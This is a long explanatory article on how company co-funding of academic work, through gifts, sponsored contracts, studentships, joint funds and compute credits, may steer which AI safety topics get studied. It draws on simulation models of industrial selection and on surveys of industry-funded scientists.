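# How industry co-funding of academic research shapes which AI safety problems get studied

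## What industry co-funding is, and what it is said to do to AI safety research

In industry co-funding of academic research, a company pays part of the cost and a government, a charity or the university itself pays the rest. In AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm, corporate sponsors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also build or host the systems under study. Critics say this money steers academics toward problems whose solutions help companies release products, and away from the dangers of the sponsors' own most advanced systems. Defenders respond that companies and academics mostly want the same problems solved.

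Financial ties between computer scientists and industry are common. According to *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, 84% of computer science professors receive at least some industry funding. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites research from 2020 that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some time taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. Both claims cover computer science as a whole rather than AI safety specifically, and a tie to a company does not show that the company changed what anyone studied. Whether funding has that effect depends partly on how the money arrives and who picks the topic.

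### The forms company money takes

The least binding form of industry co-funding is the unrestricted gift. Under Harvard University's *Policy on Distinguishing Gifts vs Sponsored Awards*, a donor may want advances in a particular area of research but prescribes no workplan and receives no deliverables, and the university's accountability for the money is "more moral than legal". The sponsor still sets the subject before the award. In 2025, Google's *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security* call offered unrestricted gifts of up to $100,000 for work in three areas, with suggested topics including fraud prevention, system hardening, watermarking and alignment. Google scored proposals partly on their fit with its own research interests. It places no legal requirements on a gift, so a professor can change direction midway, but a professor who hopes for a second award has a reason to keep to the original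 project.

The subject of a funding call can also change from year to year. Google funded 56 projects in 2025, some in safety and security categories. For 2026, Google's *Application Companion* invites proposals only on quantum computing.

Amazon's awards work in much the same way. The University of Washington's *Amazon Research Awards* (2026), guidance for the university's own faculty, lists seven topics for spring 2026, including robotics, information security, AI agents and two on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. An internal Amazon panel picks the winners and assigns each an Amazon employee as a contact, but the company takes no intellectual property. The cash is typically $70,000 to $80,000, according to the University of Central Florida's *Call for proposals* (2025). Neither Google nor Amazon lets applicants budget for overhead, so the university co-funds even a gift by finding money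 for buildings and administration elsewhere.

A sponsored research agreement is a contract that gives the company a formal say in the topic. Under Boston University's *Gift or Sponsored Agreement?*, funding counts as sponsored research if it commits the university to a specific line of inquiry, with promised effort, deliverables or milestones. *Sponsored Projects vs. Gifts* (Clark and Holmes, 2019) also lists the sponsor's "control or approval of work scope" as a distinguishing feature. The professor may well have had the idea, but the company has to accept it before it provides any funding. Under Harvard's rules, the sponsor must also approve changes of key staff, and it can end the agreement or ask for its money back if the university does not carry out the plan.

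A studentship pays for one doctoral student's stipend, fees and research costs. Under UKRI's *Industrial Doctoral Landscape Awards (IDLA)*, a British scheme, the public funder of engineering and physical sciences pays 60% and a company pays 40%. The funder gives companies vouchers in proportion to what they already contribute to the research it supports. A panel reviews each company's statement of how it will use the vouchers, and the company then sets up projects with universities of its choice. In an earlier version of the scheme, the company "defines a research project and picks an academic partner", according to the listings site Postgraduate Studentships. A company that pays less than half the cost can therefore propose first what a student will work on for four years, although a supervisor can bargain over the details or decline.

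In a joint fund, several companies, governments or charities pay into one grant programme run by a single administrator. The administrator picks the topics in consultation with any advisers, and applicants propose projects within them, so it matters who the administrator is. One example is the AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those four companies and several charities put over $10 million into the fund, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund until it announced its own closure in June 2025, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then.

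Companies also support research in kind, with computing credits or access to their models. OpenAI gives researchers up to $1,000 of credits, valid for a year. It suggests areas of interest but welcomes proposals on other questions, so researchers have more freedom over the topic than in most cash programmes. However, the credits work only on OpenAI's publicly available models, so researchers cannot use them to study a system before its release. Anthropic's programme for safety and alignment researchers likewise gives participants no access to unreleased models.

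### How a company's say can exceed its share of the cost

The share of research costs a company pays is a poor measure of its influence. The Semiconductor Research Corporation, a consortium through which chip companies have funded university research since 1982, usefully distinguishes three kinds of outside money that add to its members' own: "directed", "collaborative" and "influenced". The examples below are invented.

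Directed funding is money that an outside body, such as a government agency, gives a consortium to manage. Suppose a government gives £6 million to a consortium of AI companies, the companies add £4 million, and a committee of their employees selects the projects. The companies have then chosen all of the topics while paying 40% of the cost.

With collaborative funding, the outside body and the consortium invest jointly, but the outside body pays the university directly. Suppose a charity and a company each commit £5 million to AI safety and agree to support only projects that both approve. The charity's reviewers approve ten proposals on defending chatbots against hostile prompts and ten on whether competition leads companies to cut short their safety tests. The company approves only the proposals on hostile prompts. All £10 million therefore goes to research on hostile prompts, although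 the charity would have supported either subject.

Influenced funding is a public agency's own money, spent on research that matters to the industry with the industry's advice on what to support. The consortium never handles this money, and the arrangement need not cost its members anything. If an agency with £20 million for AI safety asks an industry body for a list of priorities and spends £12 million on them, companies have shaped £12 million of research by attending some meetings.

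A company can also have less influence over a fund than its share of the money would suggest. The UK AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a joint fund of £27 million, and attributes £5.6 million of that, about a fifth, to OpenAI. According to the UK government, Amazon's cloud business has offered up to £5 million in computing credits, and an expert board that includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser guides the work. Nothing in that structure obviously lets OpenAI pick a fifth of the projects. But a company knows a fund's subject before it joins, and it can stay out of funds whose subjects it dislikes.

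### What there is to study

AI safety includes several kinds of research. Robustness research makes models more reliable when they meet unusual or hostile inputs, such as misspelled questions or prompts written to trick them. Alignment research aims to make sure models "operate as they should do, even as their capabilities rapidly evolve", in the words of the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Interpretability research examines the inside of a model to work out how it produces its outputs. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone do severe harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a company-backed example that tests whether models could help malicious actors with dangerous virology. Research on deployment harms studies problems in the everyday use of AI products,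 such as bias, misinformation and users' emotional dependence on chatbots.

These strands overlap, which makes it hard to sort papers or grants by motive. A method that stops a chatbot from obeying hostile prompts improves deployable robustness, meaning that it makes a product more reliable. The same method may also reduce frontier risks, which are severe harms that the most capable AI systems could cause or enable, by keeping an attacker from getting help with a weapon.

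A second distinction, between model-level and developer-level questions about frontier risk, matters more for judging the sponsors. Model-level questions are about what a model can do or how to make it behave, such as whether it conceals its goals or could help a novice grow a virus. Developer-level questions are about the company's own decisions, such as how fast it builds, how well it protects its models from theft and when it releases them. In Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, the company reports that it tests new models before release and has worked with outside evaluators. A model-level study would examine whether those tests detect dangerous abilities, while a developer-level study would examine whether a bad result has ever delayed a launch and who in the company had the power to delay it.

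Whether sponsors avoid research on their "own frontier risks" depends heavily on whether the phrase covers questions about models or about the companies that develop them. Companies do pay for model-level work on severe dangers, such as the virology test and the Alignment Project. Developer-level questions are much harder to find in their calls. OpenAI lists its areas of interest for research credits under seven headings. The questions cover topics such as hidden objectives, misuse, fairness and worst-case behaviour, and nearly all are about models or their effects on society. The question closest to the company's own conduct is how "red teaming", or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, can help developers think about responsible deployment. A critic could therefore be wrong about model-level research and right about developer-level research, so the two claims need separate evidence.

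### Three rival claims

The most familiar charge, here called the product claim, is that company money pulls academics toward robustness work that companies can deploy and away from frontier risk. According to the Princeton CITP post, a company that sets the terms of a call for proposals can support those that fit its own view of a problem, and it has little reason to pay for work outside its priorities. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, add that evidence of harm can lead to regulation that cuts profits. AI safety and ethics experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) also raised concerns about commercially motivated actors' influence on research. These concerns do not establish which topics gain or lose. Amazon's seven topics fit the product claim well, but Google's 2025 call, which listed alignment beside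 fraud prevention, fits it less well.

The laboratory claim, which is nearly the opposite on alignment, is that company money pulls academics toward alignment and laboratory testing and away from harms that appear once people use the products. Its main source, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities. It found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while attention to bias and other deployment issues waned. The paper attributes this pattern both to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that treats the model itself as the source of catastrophic risk. But it sorted papers by the authors' employers and did not examine who paid for the university work. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial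 Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) cites the study when stating that research on deployment issues is "less likely to be supported", which goes beyond the study's data. Company employees may favour laboratory problems even if their employers' grants do not have the same effect on professors.

According to the shared-priorities claim, companies mainly fund what researchers would have studied anyway. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, argued this in a comment on the Princeton CITP post. Academics, companies and governments all want models that generalise better, explain themselves and keep data private, Dietterich wrote, and where such a consensus exists "there is no issue of 'control'". Dietterich also suggested that academics may be setting the companies' agendas, since companies have hired so many professors. Larry Sumney of the Semiconductor Research Corporation wrote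 in *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* that common ground between the corporation's research and that of government agencies was not difficult to find. Dietterich made an exception, though, for research on power and on how AI affects society, where universities "must act as a counterweight" to the profit motive. Developer-level questions plausibly fall within that exception.

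The claims make different predictions about how the mix of research changes when company money arrives:

| Share of research on | Product claim | Laboratory claim | Shared-priorities claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployable robustness | Rises | May rise, as part of laboratory testing | Little change |
| Alignment and dangerous-capability evaluation | Falls | Rises | Little change |
| Deployment harms | No clear prediction | Falls | Little change |
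| Developer-level questions | Falls | No clear prediction | Little change |

A simple comparison of sponsored and unsponsored researchers cannot test these predictions, because sponsors choose people who already work on suitable subjects. Following the same researchers before and after an award, or comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed one, is more informative. An even better test is to study a funding shock, a sudden change in the available money that has nothing to do with a researcher's merits. If researchers keep the same topics through such a change, that supports the shared-priorities claim. Applicants' own accounts are weaker evidence. Google asks applicants what its money would make possible, and in one high-scoring answer it reprints, the applicant writes that the work "cannot be conducted" without funding, but anyone applying for a grant has a reason to write that.

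The shared-priorities claim can also be wrong about the field as a whole even if it is right about every individual researcher. If a company supports only people who already study robustness, none of them changes topic, but their groups grow, train more students and publish more than their colleagues' groups. This effect is called industrial selection. To detect it, a study has to measure the whole field's output as well as individual careers.

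Such measurements depend on knowing who received the money, and the records are incomplete. The University of Washington asks departments to put Amazon's awards into existing gift funds rather than open a new one for each. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more than a thousand people on Meta's own list of award and fellowship recipients, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged the company's support. Some recipients may have published nothing relevant, but others evidently did not disclose the funding, since the same researchers found numerous papers with undisclosed ties. A study that sorts papers by their acknowledgements will therefore count some sponsored work as independent, which will tend to make any effect of the money look smaller than it is.

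## How funding can shift a field's topics without changing any researcher's views

Holman and Bruner (2017) coined the term "industrial selection" in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*. They used a simulated scientific community to show that industrial selection can bias a field without corrupting any of its researchers, as long as they already differ. Their simulation models scientists reaching the wrong answer to a medical question, so applying it to a field's choice of questions requires a further argument.

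### A cheaper test for heart drugs

Holman and Bruner pair the model with the history of antiarrhythmic drugs, which suppress irregular heartbeats. An irregular heartbeat precedes most heart attacks, and in the late 1970s some cardiologists believed that suppressing it would prevent the attack. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed this, warned that the drugs might endanger some patients' lives. The Harvard group treated only high-risk patients and judged a drug by whether patients died. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, judged a drug by whether it suppressed the irregular heartbeats, a test that took days or weeks and cost far less than following patients for years.

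Drug companies looking for academic partners went to researchers who used the quicker test. Manufacturers also arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the American drug regulator should evaluate the drugs. One speaker there called counting cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". Researchers with other views attended but did not present. During the early 1980s the quicker test became the default, even among researchers without industry money. After Winkle found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, the companies cancelled Winkle's contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' risk of dying. By one estimate that Holman and Bruner cite, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

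Morganroth recommended the same methods before and after starting to work with industry, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Holman and Bruner conclude that the companies did not need to change anyone's mind. The companies gave more resources to researchers whose views already suited them, and those researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on the regulator's advisory panels. A sceptic could still suspect that the money affected them unconsciously, so Holman and Bruner built a model with simulated scientists whom money cannot influence.

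### How the model works

Twenty simulated scientists compare a drug with no treatment. The drug succeeds 45% of the time and no treatment 50%, but the scientists do not know this. In each round, every scientist picks the option they currently think is better and tries it on a number of patients. They then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, following Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Holman and Bruner took this part of their model from earlier work by the philosopher Kevin Zollman.

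The scientists in the model differ in capacity and method. Each starts with the capacity to run between 50 and 100 trials a round, and each uses a method that can make an option look better or worse than it is. For example, one scientist may count a patient as a success when the heartbeat steadies and another only when the patient survives, so the same drug might appear to work 49% of the time to the first and 41% to the second. The model draws each scientist's apparent success rate from a bell curve centred on the true rate. A wider curve means that methods vary more across the field.

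Industry funds every scientist whose method makes the drug look better than it is by more than a set margin (three percentage points in the main runs). A scientist who sees the drug succeed 49% of the time gets funding, while one who sees 47% does not. The funding pays for extra trials, 20 a round in some runs and 100 in others, but does not change the scientist's method or beliefs.

The extra trials matter in two ways. They put more favourable data in front of colleagues, who revise their beliefs accordingly, and they also affect whom newcomers learn from. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist leaves and a new one arrives. The newcomer copies the method of an existing scientist *k* with this probability:

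P(copy *k*) = trials run by *k* ÷ trials run by all the remaining scientists

Suppose the 19 remaining scientists run 75 trials each. Each then has a 5.3% chance of being the one the newcomer imitates. If industry pays for 100 extra trials by one of them, that scientist's chance rises to 175 in 1,525, or 11.5%.

Even modest funding made the community significantly less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the chance further. Variety in methods reduced it somewhat even without industry money, because some scientists' methods favoured the drug from the start. When all the scientists used the same method, industry had nobody to single out for funding, so the selection effect disappeared.

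### Why independent grants can make the bias worse

Holman and Bruner also tested public funding as a remedy. They added a second funder to the model, named the NSF after the American science agency, and tried two policies. Under the "meritocratic" policy, the NSF supports everyone who runs more than 75 trials a round, whoever paid for them. Scientists' capacities start out evenly spread between 50 and 100, so about half qualify unaided. With 20 extra trials from industry, a scientist needs a capacity of only 55, which about nine in ten have. Public money therefore goes disproportionately to the scientists industry chose, and the community does worse than it would under a more discriminating funder. In the heart-drug case, many industry-funded researchers also held public grants.

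Under the "selective" policy, the public funder ignores industry-funded trials when it decides who qualifies. This significantly improved the community's results in the model, but a real funder would have to know who paid for each trial. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the model assumes the funder has this information, while real disclosures of financial interests are seriously flawed. The objection applies with some force to technology research, where many of Meta's award recipients never appear in the acknowledgements.

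### When industry has to learn whom to fund

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto also doubted that industry could know each scientist's success rate in advance, since the scientists don't know it themselves. In their own simulation, a company starts without this knowledge and learns by funding scientists. After each result, it becomes more likely to fund that scientist again if the result was favourable and less likely if it wasn't. It makes half its choices at random to avoid missing scientists who would suit it better. The simulation has 100 scientists and runs for 400 rounds.

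They expected the bias to be weaker under these conditions. Instead, the company could still prevent the scientists from agreeing on the truth, and when methods varied enough, it could lead them to the opposite conclusion. The 2017 model's main finding therefore holds even after an unrealistic assumption is corrected. However, a company that never experimented failed, because it committed too early to whichever scientists looked favourable in the first few rounds.

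Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto then added a funder that picks scientists at random. With both funders active, methods had to vary more before the company could pull the community towards the wrong answer. Random funding delayed the bias but did not eliminate it, and in some runs the scientists never fully agreed on the truth. The researchers suggest that public agencies consider lotteries among proposals that pass a quality check. But they did not simulate a merit-based funder, so they cannot directly compare a lottery with ordinary peer review.

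In this simulation, only funded scientists produce results, and the company can fund as many as it likes. When it is the only funder, it controls all of the evidence, which gives it far more power than any AI company has over universities. The runs with two funders are more realistic. On the other hand, every scientist keeps the same method throughout, so the bias does not depend on newcomers copying the most productive scientists.

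### From answers to topics

In both models, the harm is that researchers miss the correct answer, but a field's choice of topics has no correct answer in that sense. A hundred papers on robustness are not evidence against frontier risk, so the part of the mechanism that works by giving colleagues a lot of favourable data does not apply to topic choice.

The part of the mechanism that works through output and training carries over to topic choice, because many students stay with their supervisor's subject. A company that funds robustness researchers therefore increases robustness's share of both current papers and the next generation of researchers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues briefly extend the argument to topics when they warn that researchers whom industry picks for their "methods, topic choices, or approaches" may have a disproportionate effect on the direction of technology research.

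Other modellers have looked more directly at what scientists choose to work on. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) treats a scientific community as a population under selection and argues that the community's structure weeds out high-risk, high-reward projects even without industry involvement. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, simulated a form of influence that directs scientists to experiments they can expect to learn little from, and concluded that industry influence plausibly threatens collective deliberation.

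Funders can also select researchers by topic more easily than by their likely results. The company in the 2023 simulation had to experiment to find out whose work suited it, whereas a funder can read a grant proposal's topic on the first page.

### How public money can amplify a sponsor's choice

This illustrative example does not come from any of these papers. A public fund has 100 units a year for two topics, A and B, and at first splits them equally. A sponsor adds 25 units a year to A only. From the second year, the public fund divides its money according to each topic's output the year before, and output is proportional to funding.

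| Year | Public money for A | Sponsor's money for A | Public money for B | A's share of all funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 50 | 60% |
| 2 | 60 | 25 | 40 | 68% |
| 3 | 68 | 25 | 32 | 74.4% |
| 10 | 93.3 | 25 | 6.7 | 94.6% |

Each year, A's new share is (100 × its old share + 25) ÷ 125. B loses a fifth of its funding every year, so A's share approaches 100%, even though the sponsor never provides more than a fifth of the money.

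The outcome depends on how the public fund responds. If it keeps its equal split, A stays at 60%. If it gives 37.5 units to A and 62.5 to B, the topics are level. Holman and Bruner's selective policy, which ignores sponsored output, amounts to the equal split here, so it stops the drift but does not undo the sponsor's initial effect. A simple lottery may not even stop the drift, because a random draw reproduces the mix of topics among the applicants. If most applicants work on A because it was better funded last year, most of the winners will too.

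The most important assumption is that the hundredth unit of money buys as much research as the first. If a topic instead needs four times the money to double its output, A's share rises to 64% in the second year and levels off at about 67%. If the sponsor withdraws after the third year, A keeps 74.4% of the money indefinitely in the original version, but with diminishing returns the two topics' shares drift back towards equality. The example also assumes that the public budget is fixed, that public funding depends only on output, that a unit of research costs the same in both topics and that researchers can put new money to use at once.

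Research on university ties to industry gives some support to both the loop and its limits. *What, Me Worry?* (Holman 2021) reviews studies which find that academics who work with industry publish more, and that moderate ties improve their chances of winning public grants. One study found that output fell once industry was involved in more than 30% to 40% of a researcher's projects. Another found that very close ties damaged a researcher's reputation among peers. But academics who work with industry tend to be prolific already, so the money does not explain all of the difference. Holman adds that this literature mostly counts papers and ranks journals, so it is poorly suited to detecting distortion in what researchers study.

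Deliberate compensation, as in the 37.5 and 62.5 split, has some support among philosophers who model science. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) suggest that if one funder puts everything into one topic, other funders might branch out. They note that laboratories with specialised equipment cannot easily change subject, and that their proposal may not apply where industry provides much of the money. If the sponsor gave A more than 100 units, the public fund could not level the topics even by giving everything to B. Chesterman and Loy note that Google spent $1.5 billion on its subsidiary DeepMind, as much as the US federal government allocated to non-defence academic AI research. That money went to Google's own laboratory, not to universities, but it shows how easily a company could outspend public funders on a topic it cared about.

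### Knowledge a company cannot keep to itself

Industrial selection explains how a sponsor's preferences spread, but not why the sponsor has them. Economists have offered an explanation since Richard Nelson's 1959 work on basic science. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that information is costly to discover but cheap to copy. Arrow's example is a metal found, after elaborate tests, to resist high heat. With a very elaborate patent, the discoverer might charge everyone who uses the metal for that property, but could hardly charge an inventor who hears of the discovery and goes on to test similar metals. Secrecy also offers limited protection, because a company reveals much of what it knows by using it, and its staff move to other firms. A company that pays for research therefore bears the whole cost and the risk of failure but collects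 only part of the benefit. Arrow concluded that private firms very probably spend too little on research.

By the same reasoning, companies should most neglect topics whose benefits go mainly to others. Suppose two safety projects each cost £1 million. One makes a sponsor's chatbot more resistant to hostile prompts and is worth £3 million to society, of which the sponsor captures £2 million. The other produces a test for dangerous biological knowledge that any company or regulator can use. It is worth £20 million to society but only £500,000 to the sponsor. A sponsor interested only in profit pays for the first project but not the second. Companies can reduce the problem by sharing the cost, which is one reason to expect joint funds to support tests that the whole industry needs.

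This argument supports the product claim less than it may seem to. University research is usually published, so a company that wanted exclusive knowledge would do the work itself. A company that pays professors must value something else as well, perhaps recruitment, reputation or early access to results, and those benefits could come from work on almost any topic. Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, also withdrew part of the 1959 paper's account, which had partly assumed that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses. Nelson came to think that most modern science, including computer science, belongs to fields that exist to solve practical problems, even where the research aims at deep understanding. Alignment research fits that description, since a model that reliably does what its users intend is a better product. Companies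 may therefore have commercial reasons to fund alignment as well as robustness.

A sponsor has reason to avoid developer-level questions whether or not it could keep the results to itself. If a study found that a company had released a model against its own testers' advice, for example, the finding could cost the company money even if nobody else used it.

### True research on other causes

Companies sometimes fund accurate research because it draws attention away from their own part in a harm. *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) describes how Coca-Cola paid for and publicised research on the benefits of exercise. Exercise does affect weight. Critics were concerned that the research shifted blame for obesity from sugary drinks to inactivity, but they did not accuse the scientists of fraud. Tobacco companies, which also paid university scientists through a research council,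 promoted work on asbestos and air pollution as causes of lung disease. The sugar industry funded studies of dietary fat and heart disease, while egg and dairy industry groups funded studies of sugar and heart disease.

O'Connor and Freeborn use a simple probability model to show that this can mislead even a perfectly rational audience. Suppose someone thinks it 60% likely that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40% likely that inactivity does. Learning that obesity has risen should raise those figures to 77% and 52%. If good research then convinces them that inactivity is definitely a cause, their confidence that sugary drinks are one should fall to 63%, because inactivity already accounts for some of the rise, an effect statisticians call "explaining away".

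O'Connor and Freeborn argue that accurate research can still lead to inaccurate beliefs, because the audience hears too much about one cause and too little about the other. Distraction often also works through industrial selection, as when Coca-Cola promoted academics who already favoured its message.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same pattern in technology research. Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted studies of "nudges", such as labels that discourage users from sharing false posts. These studies drew attention to users' behaviour and away from the design of the platforms. A grant programme on how criminals misuse chatbots would be a similar case in AI safety if it drew attention away from companies' decisions about when to release them. Research on misuse is valuable in its own right, so funding it would not show that the sponsor meant to distract anyone.

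Explaining away works only when people already know that a harm has happened. It could apply to users' emotional dependence on chatbots, where research on loneliness might make product design look less important. It does not fit an AI-assisted pandemic, which has not happened and so has no causes to weigh against each other. Another kind of distraction that O'Connor and Freeborn describe would fit that case better. Oil and gas interests have publicised genuine research on wind turbines' effects on wildlife to make a climate policy look harmful. An AI company could similarly fund accurate studies of what society loses when safety rules delay a useful model.

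### How far the argument reaches in AI safety

Industrial selection can change a field's topics only if its researchers already work on different things, as AI safety researchers do. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that interpretability and other work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. Over the same period, the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling grew from 18% to 60%, while agent foundations, the most theoretical group, shrank from 17.6% to 0.6%. The early percentages may be unstable because the field was still small. The paper links the change to the spread of large language models and chat products and does not test whether funding contributed.

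In Holman and Bruner's simulation, a scientist leaves only about once in 50 rounds, so newcomers change the field slowly. AI safety has grown fast enough for newcomers to outnumber established researchers within a few years, so selection could change its topics much faster. But researchers may also have switched topics once chatbots became widespread. Studies of federal funding cuts can help show how readily academics do that when funding shifts.

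Differences in cost could also explain this pattern. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, a computational paper can cost under $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. The quick test for heart drugs had a similar advantage over counting deaths. If public money follows output, a cheaper topic can come to dominate without any sponsor. Suppose the 100-unit example has no sponsor and research on B costs twice as much as research on A. A's share of the public money then rises from 50% to 67% in the second year and 80% in the third. The dominance of technical work in AI safety is therefore weak evidence of company influence. *Studying People to Study AI* notes that OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants and the British government's Alignment Project both mainly supported technical research.

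Industrial selection also does not by itself determine which topics gain. If companies mostly fund robustness, the result matches the product claim, and if they mostly fund alignment and testing, it matches the laboratory claim. Developer-level research seems likely to lose ground either way, because few people work on it and sponsors rarely ask for it. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026), an essay on AI-driven science, raises the concern that research outside a dominant agenda becomes "slower, less visible, and less fundable" even if no one prohibits it, but does not measure this effect.

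Defenders of company funding can reply that AI safety has been short of money, and that a sponsor who funds one topic may help all of them grow. In the example, B still receives 50 units in the first year, so its share of the field falls but it loses no money. It might even gain, if researchers on A develop tools that researchers on B can use, or if the field's growth persuades the government to spend more. But if the government allocates money according to output, the public budget for the field has to grow by 25 units every year, as much as the sponsor contributes, just to keep B at 50.

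The reply is also weaker if the field is short of people rather than money. If only a limited number of academics can supervise safety research, a sponsor's grants for A may draw some of them away from B even if B's budget stays the same. B need not lose anyone if the grants instead bring in people from other parts of computer science.

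## What sponsored researchers and students report

Industrial selection can shift a field even if no researcher changes topic for money, but some researchers may also do so. Social scientists have been asking researchers about this since the 1980s. The most complete figures come from surveys of American life scientists led by David Blumenthal, a health policy researcher at Harvard. The evidence from AI researchers is more recent but consists mainly of interviews.

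### Commercial considerations in the choice of topic

For *University-industry research relationships in biotechnology*, Blumenthal, Gluck and colleagues (1986) surveyed more than 1,200 faculty members at 40 major American universities. Biotechnology researchers with industry support published more, patented more and earned more than colleagues without it. They were also much more likely to say that commercial considerations had influenced their choice of projects. Harris reported in Harvard's student newspaper (*Industry Funds Sway Researchers' Aims, Says Harvard Study*) that industry-supported researchers were four times as likely to let commercial applications redirect their work, and that a quarter of them felt constrained by their sponsors' concerns.

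Sponsored scientists at Harvard told the newspaper they felt no such pressure. Howard Goodman, who ran a ten-year research project on a $50 million grant from the chemical company Hoechst, said the company had "no influence whatsoever" on his group's choice of projects and that few of the group's questions had obvious commercial potential. The university's patents officer said companies supported leading groups in the hope of rare basic findings and a view of current science. These accounts fit the survey, in which most sponsored researchers did not report feeling constrained. But a company that picks a group for what it already studies has little need to influence its projects afterwards.

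Blumenthal, Campbell and Causino ran a larger survey in 1994 and 1995, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1996. They wrote to life scientists at the 50 universities with the most funding from the US National Institutes of Health. Of 3,169 eligible faculty members, 2,052 (65%) replied, and 28% of those had research support from industry. Of the respondents with industry support, 35% said they had taken commercial considerations into account when choosing topics, compared with 14% of those without it.

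Faculty with industry money were 21 percentage points more likely to consider commerce when choosing topics, but faculty without it were far more numerous. Supported researchers who considered commerce made up about 10% of all respondents, and unsupported researchers who did so made up another 10%, so roughly half of the commercially influenced choices were made without industry support. If the money caused the entire gap, it changed how about 6% of all respondents chose their topics.

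The money may have caused much less than that, because companies could have picked people who were already commercially minded. Suppose a fifth of faculty members think about commercial uses, and funding doesn't change anyone's thinking. If companies fund half of that group and 22.5% of everyone else, 28% of the faculty have industry money. A survey would then find commercial thinking among 36% of the funded and 14% of the unfunded, almost exactly the published result. Blumenthal and colleagues cautioned in 1986 that their data did not establish causation.

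The 1996 survey could also understate industry's influence, because some of the respondents it counted as unsupported had probably received gifts from companies. This would make supported and unsupported respondents look more alike than they otherwise would. Campbell, Koski and Blumenthal (2004), in *The Triple Helix*, a review of research on industry ties, report that 43% of life scientists at the top 50 universities had received research gifts from companies, separately from any grant or contract. Most often these were biological materials, but 15% of the scientists had received discretionary funds.

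The question about commercial considerations also covers very different decisions. A researcher who abandons an important problem because no company will pay for it would answer yes, and so would one who uses market demand to choose between two equally interesting projects. The answer does not show which topics gained, either. A professor who takes commerce into account could move towards either robustness or alignment, so even the same result among AI safety researchers would not distinguish the product claim from the laboratory claim.

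Federal agencies also influence the direction of research whenever they accept or reject a proposal, as the plant biologist John Harada pointed out in UC Davis' *Do Funding Sources Shape Research, Stifle Communication?*. Alan Olmstead, who directed an institute at the same university, went further and called government the greatest threat to academic freedom. Researchers who need outside money therefore often have to choose between a company's priorities and another funder's.

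### Secrecy and delay

Secrecy can affect which topics a field studies, because researchers cannot follow up results they have never seen. According to Harris, 12% of industry-funded researchers in the 1986 survey said they were more likely to keep results secret, compared with 3% of the others. In the 1996 survey, 14.5% of industry-supported faculty reported that their work had led to trade secrets, compared with 4.7% of those without support.

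Companies reported trade secrets more often than professors did. A survey of 106 biotechnology firms, covered in 1986 by the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet, found that 41% of those with university research ties had obtained at least one trade secret from the work they supported. This gap could arise even if the professors hid nothing, because a company that supports ten researchers counts towards the 41% if it gets a secret from just one of them.

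Blumenthal (1997) examined publication delays and refusals to share results in more detail, using replies from 2,167 of 3,394 life scientists (64%). Of those who replied, 19.8% said that publication of their results had been delayed by more than six months at least once in the previous three years, and 8.9% said they had refused to share results with other university scientists. Both figures include scientists with and without industry funding. Reasons for delay included patent applications, disputes over ownership and the wish to protect a scientific lead.

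In *Industry-University Collaborations in Canada, Japan, the UK and USA*, 28% of the respondents who reported a publication delay, or about one in 18 of all respondents, said the purpose was to slow the spread of unwanted results. This category was meant to include both pressure from sponsors and self-censorship, so the figure does not show how often a company was responsible. Many universities have since limited how long a sponsor's contract can delay a paper.

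Industry ties predicted publication delays only modestly after Blumenthal adjusted for other factors. A research relationship with a company raised the odds of a delay by 34%, while involvement in commercialising university research roughly tripled them. If 15% of researchers with neither kind of involvement had delayed a paper, the figure would be about 19% for those with a company relationship and 36% for those commercialising research. Commercialisation also predicted refusal to share, but Blumenthal did not list industry ties among the significant predictors. Holman's review cites larger differences, with industry-funded researchers twice as likely to refuse requests for data or materials and to delay publication.

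Researchers can probably report delays more accurately than their reasons for choosing a topic. People remember when a paper was held back for six months, although some may not want to admit it. The life science figures may still be a poor guide to AI safety, where patents are probably less important. But six months is long enough for an AI company to replace the model that a paper tests.

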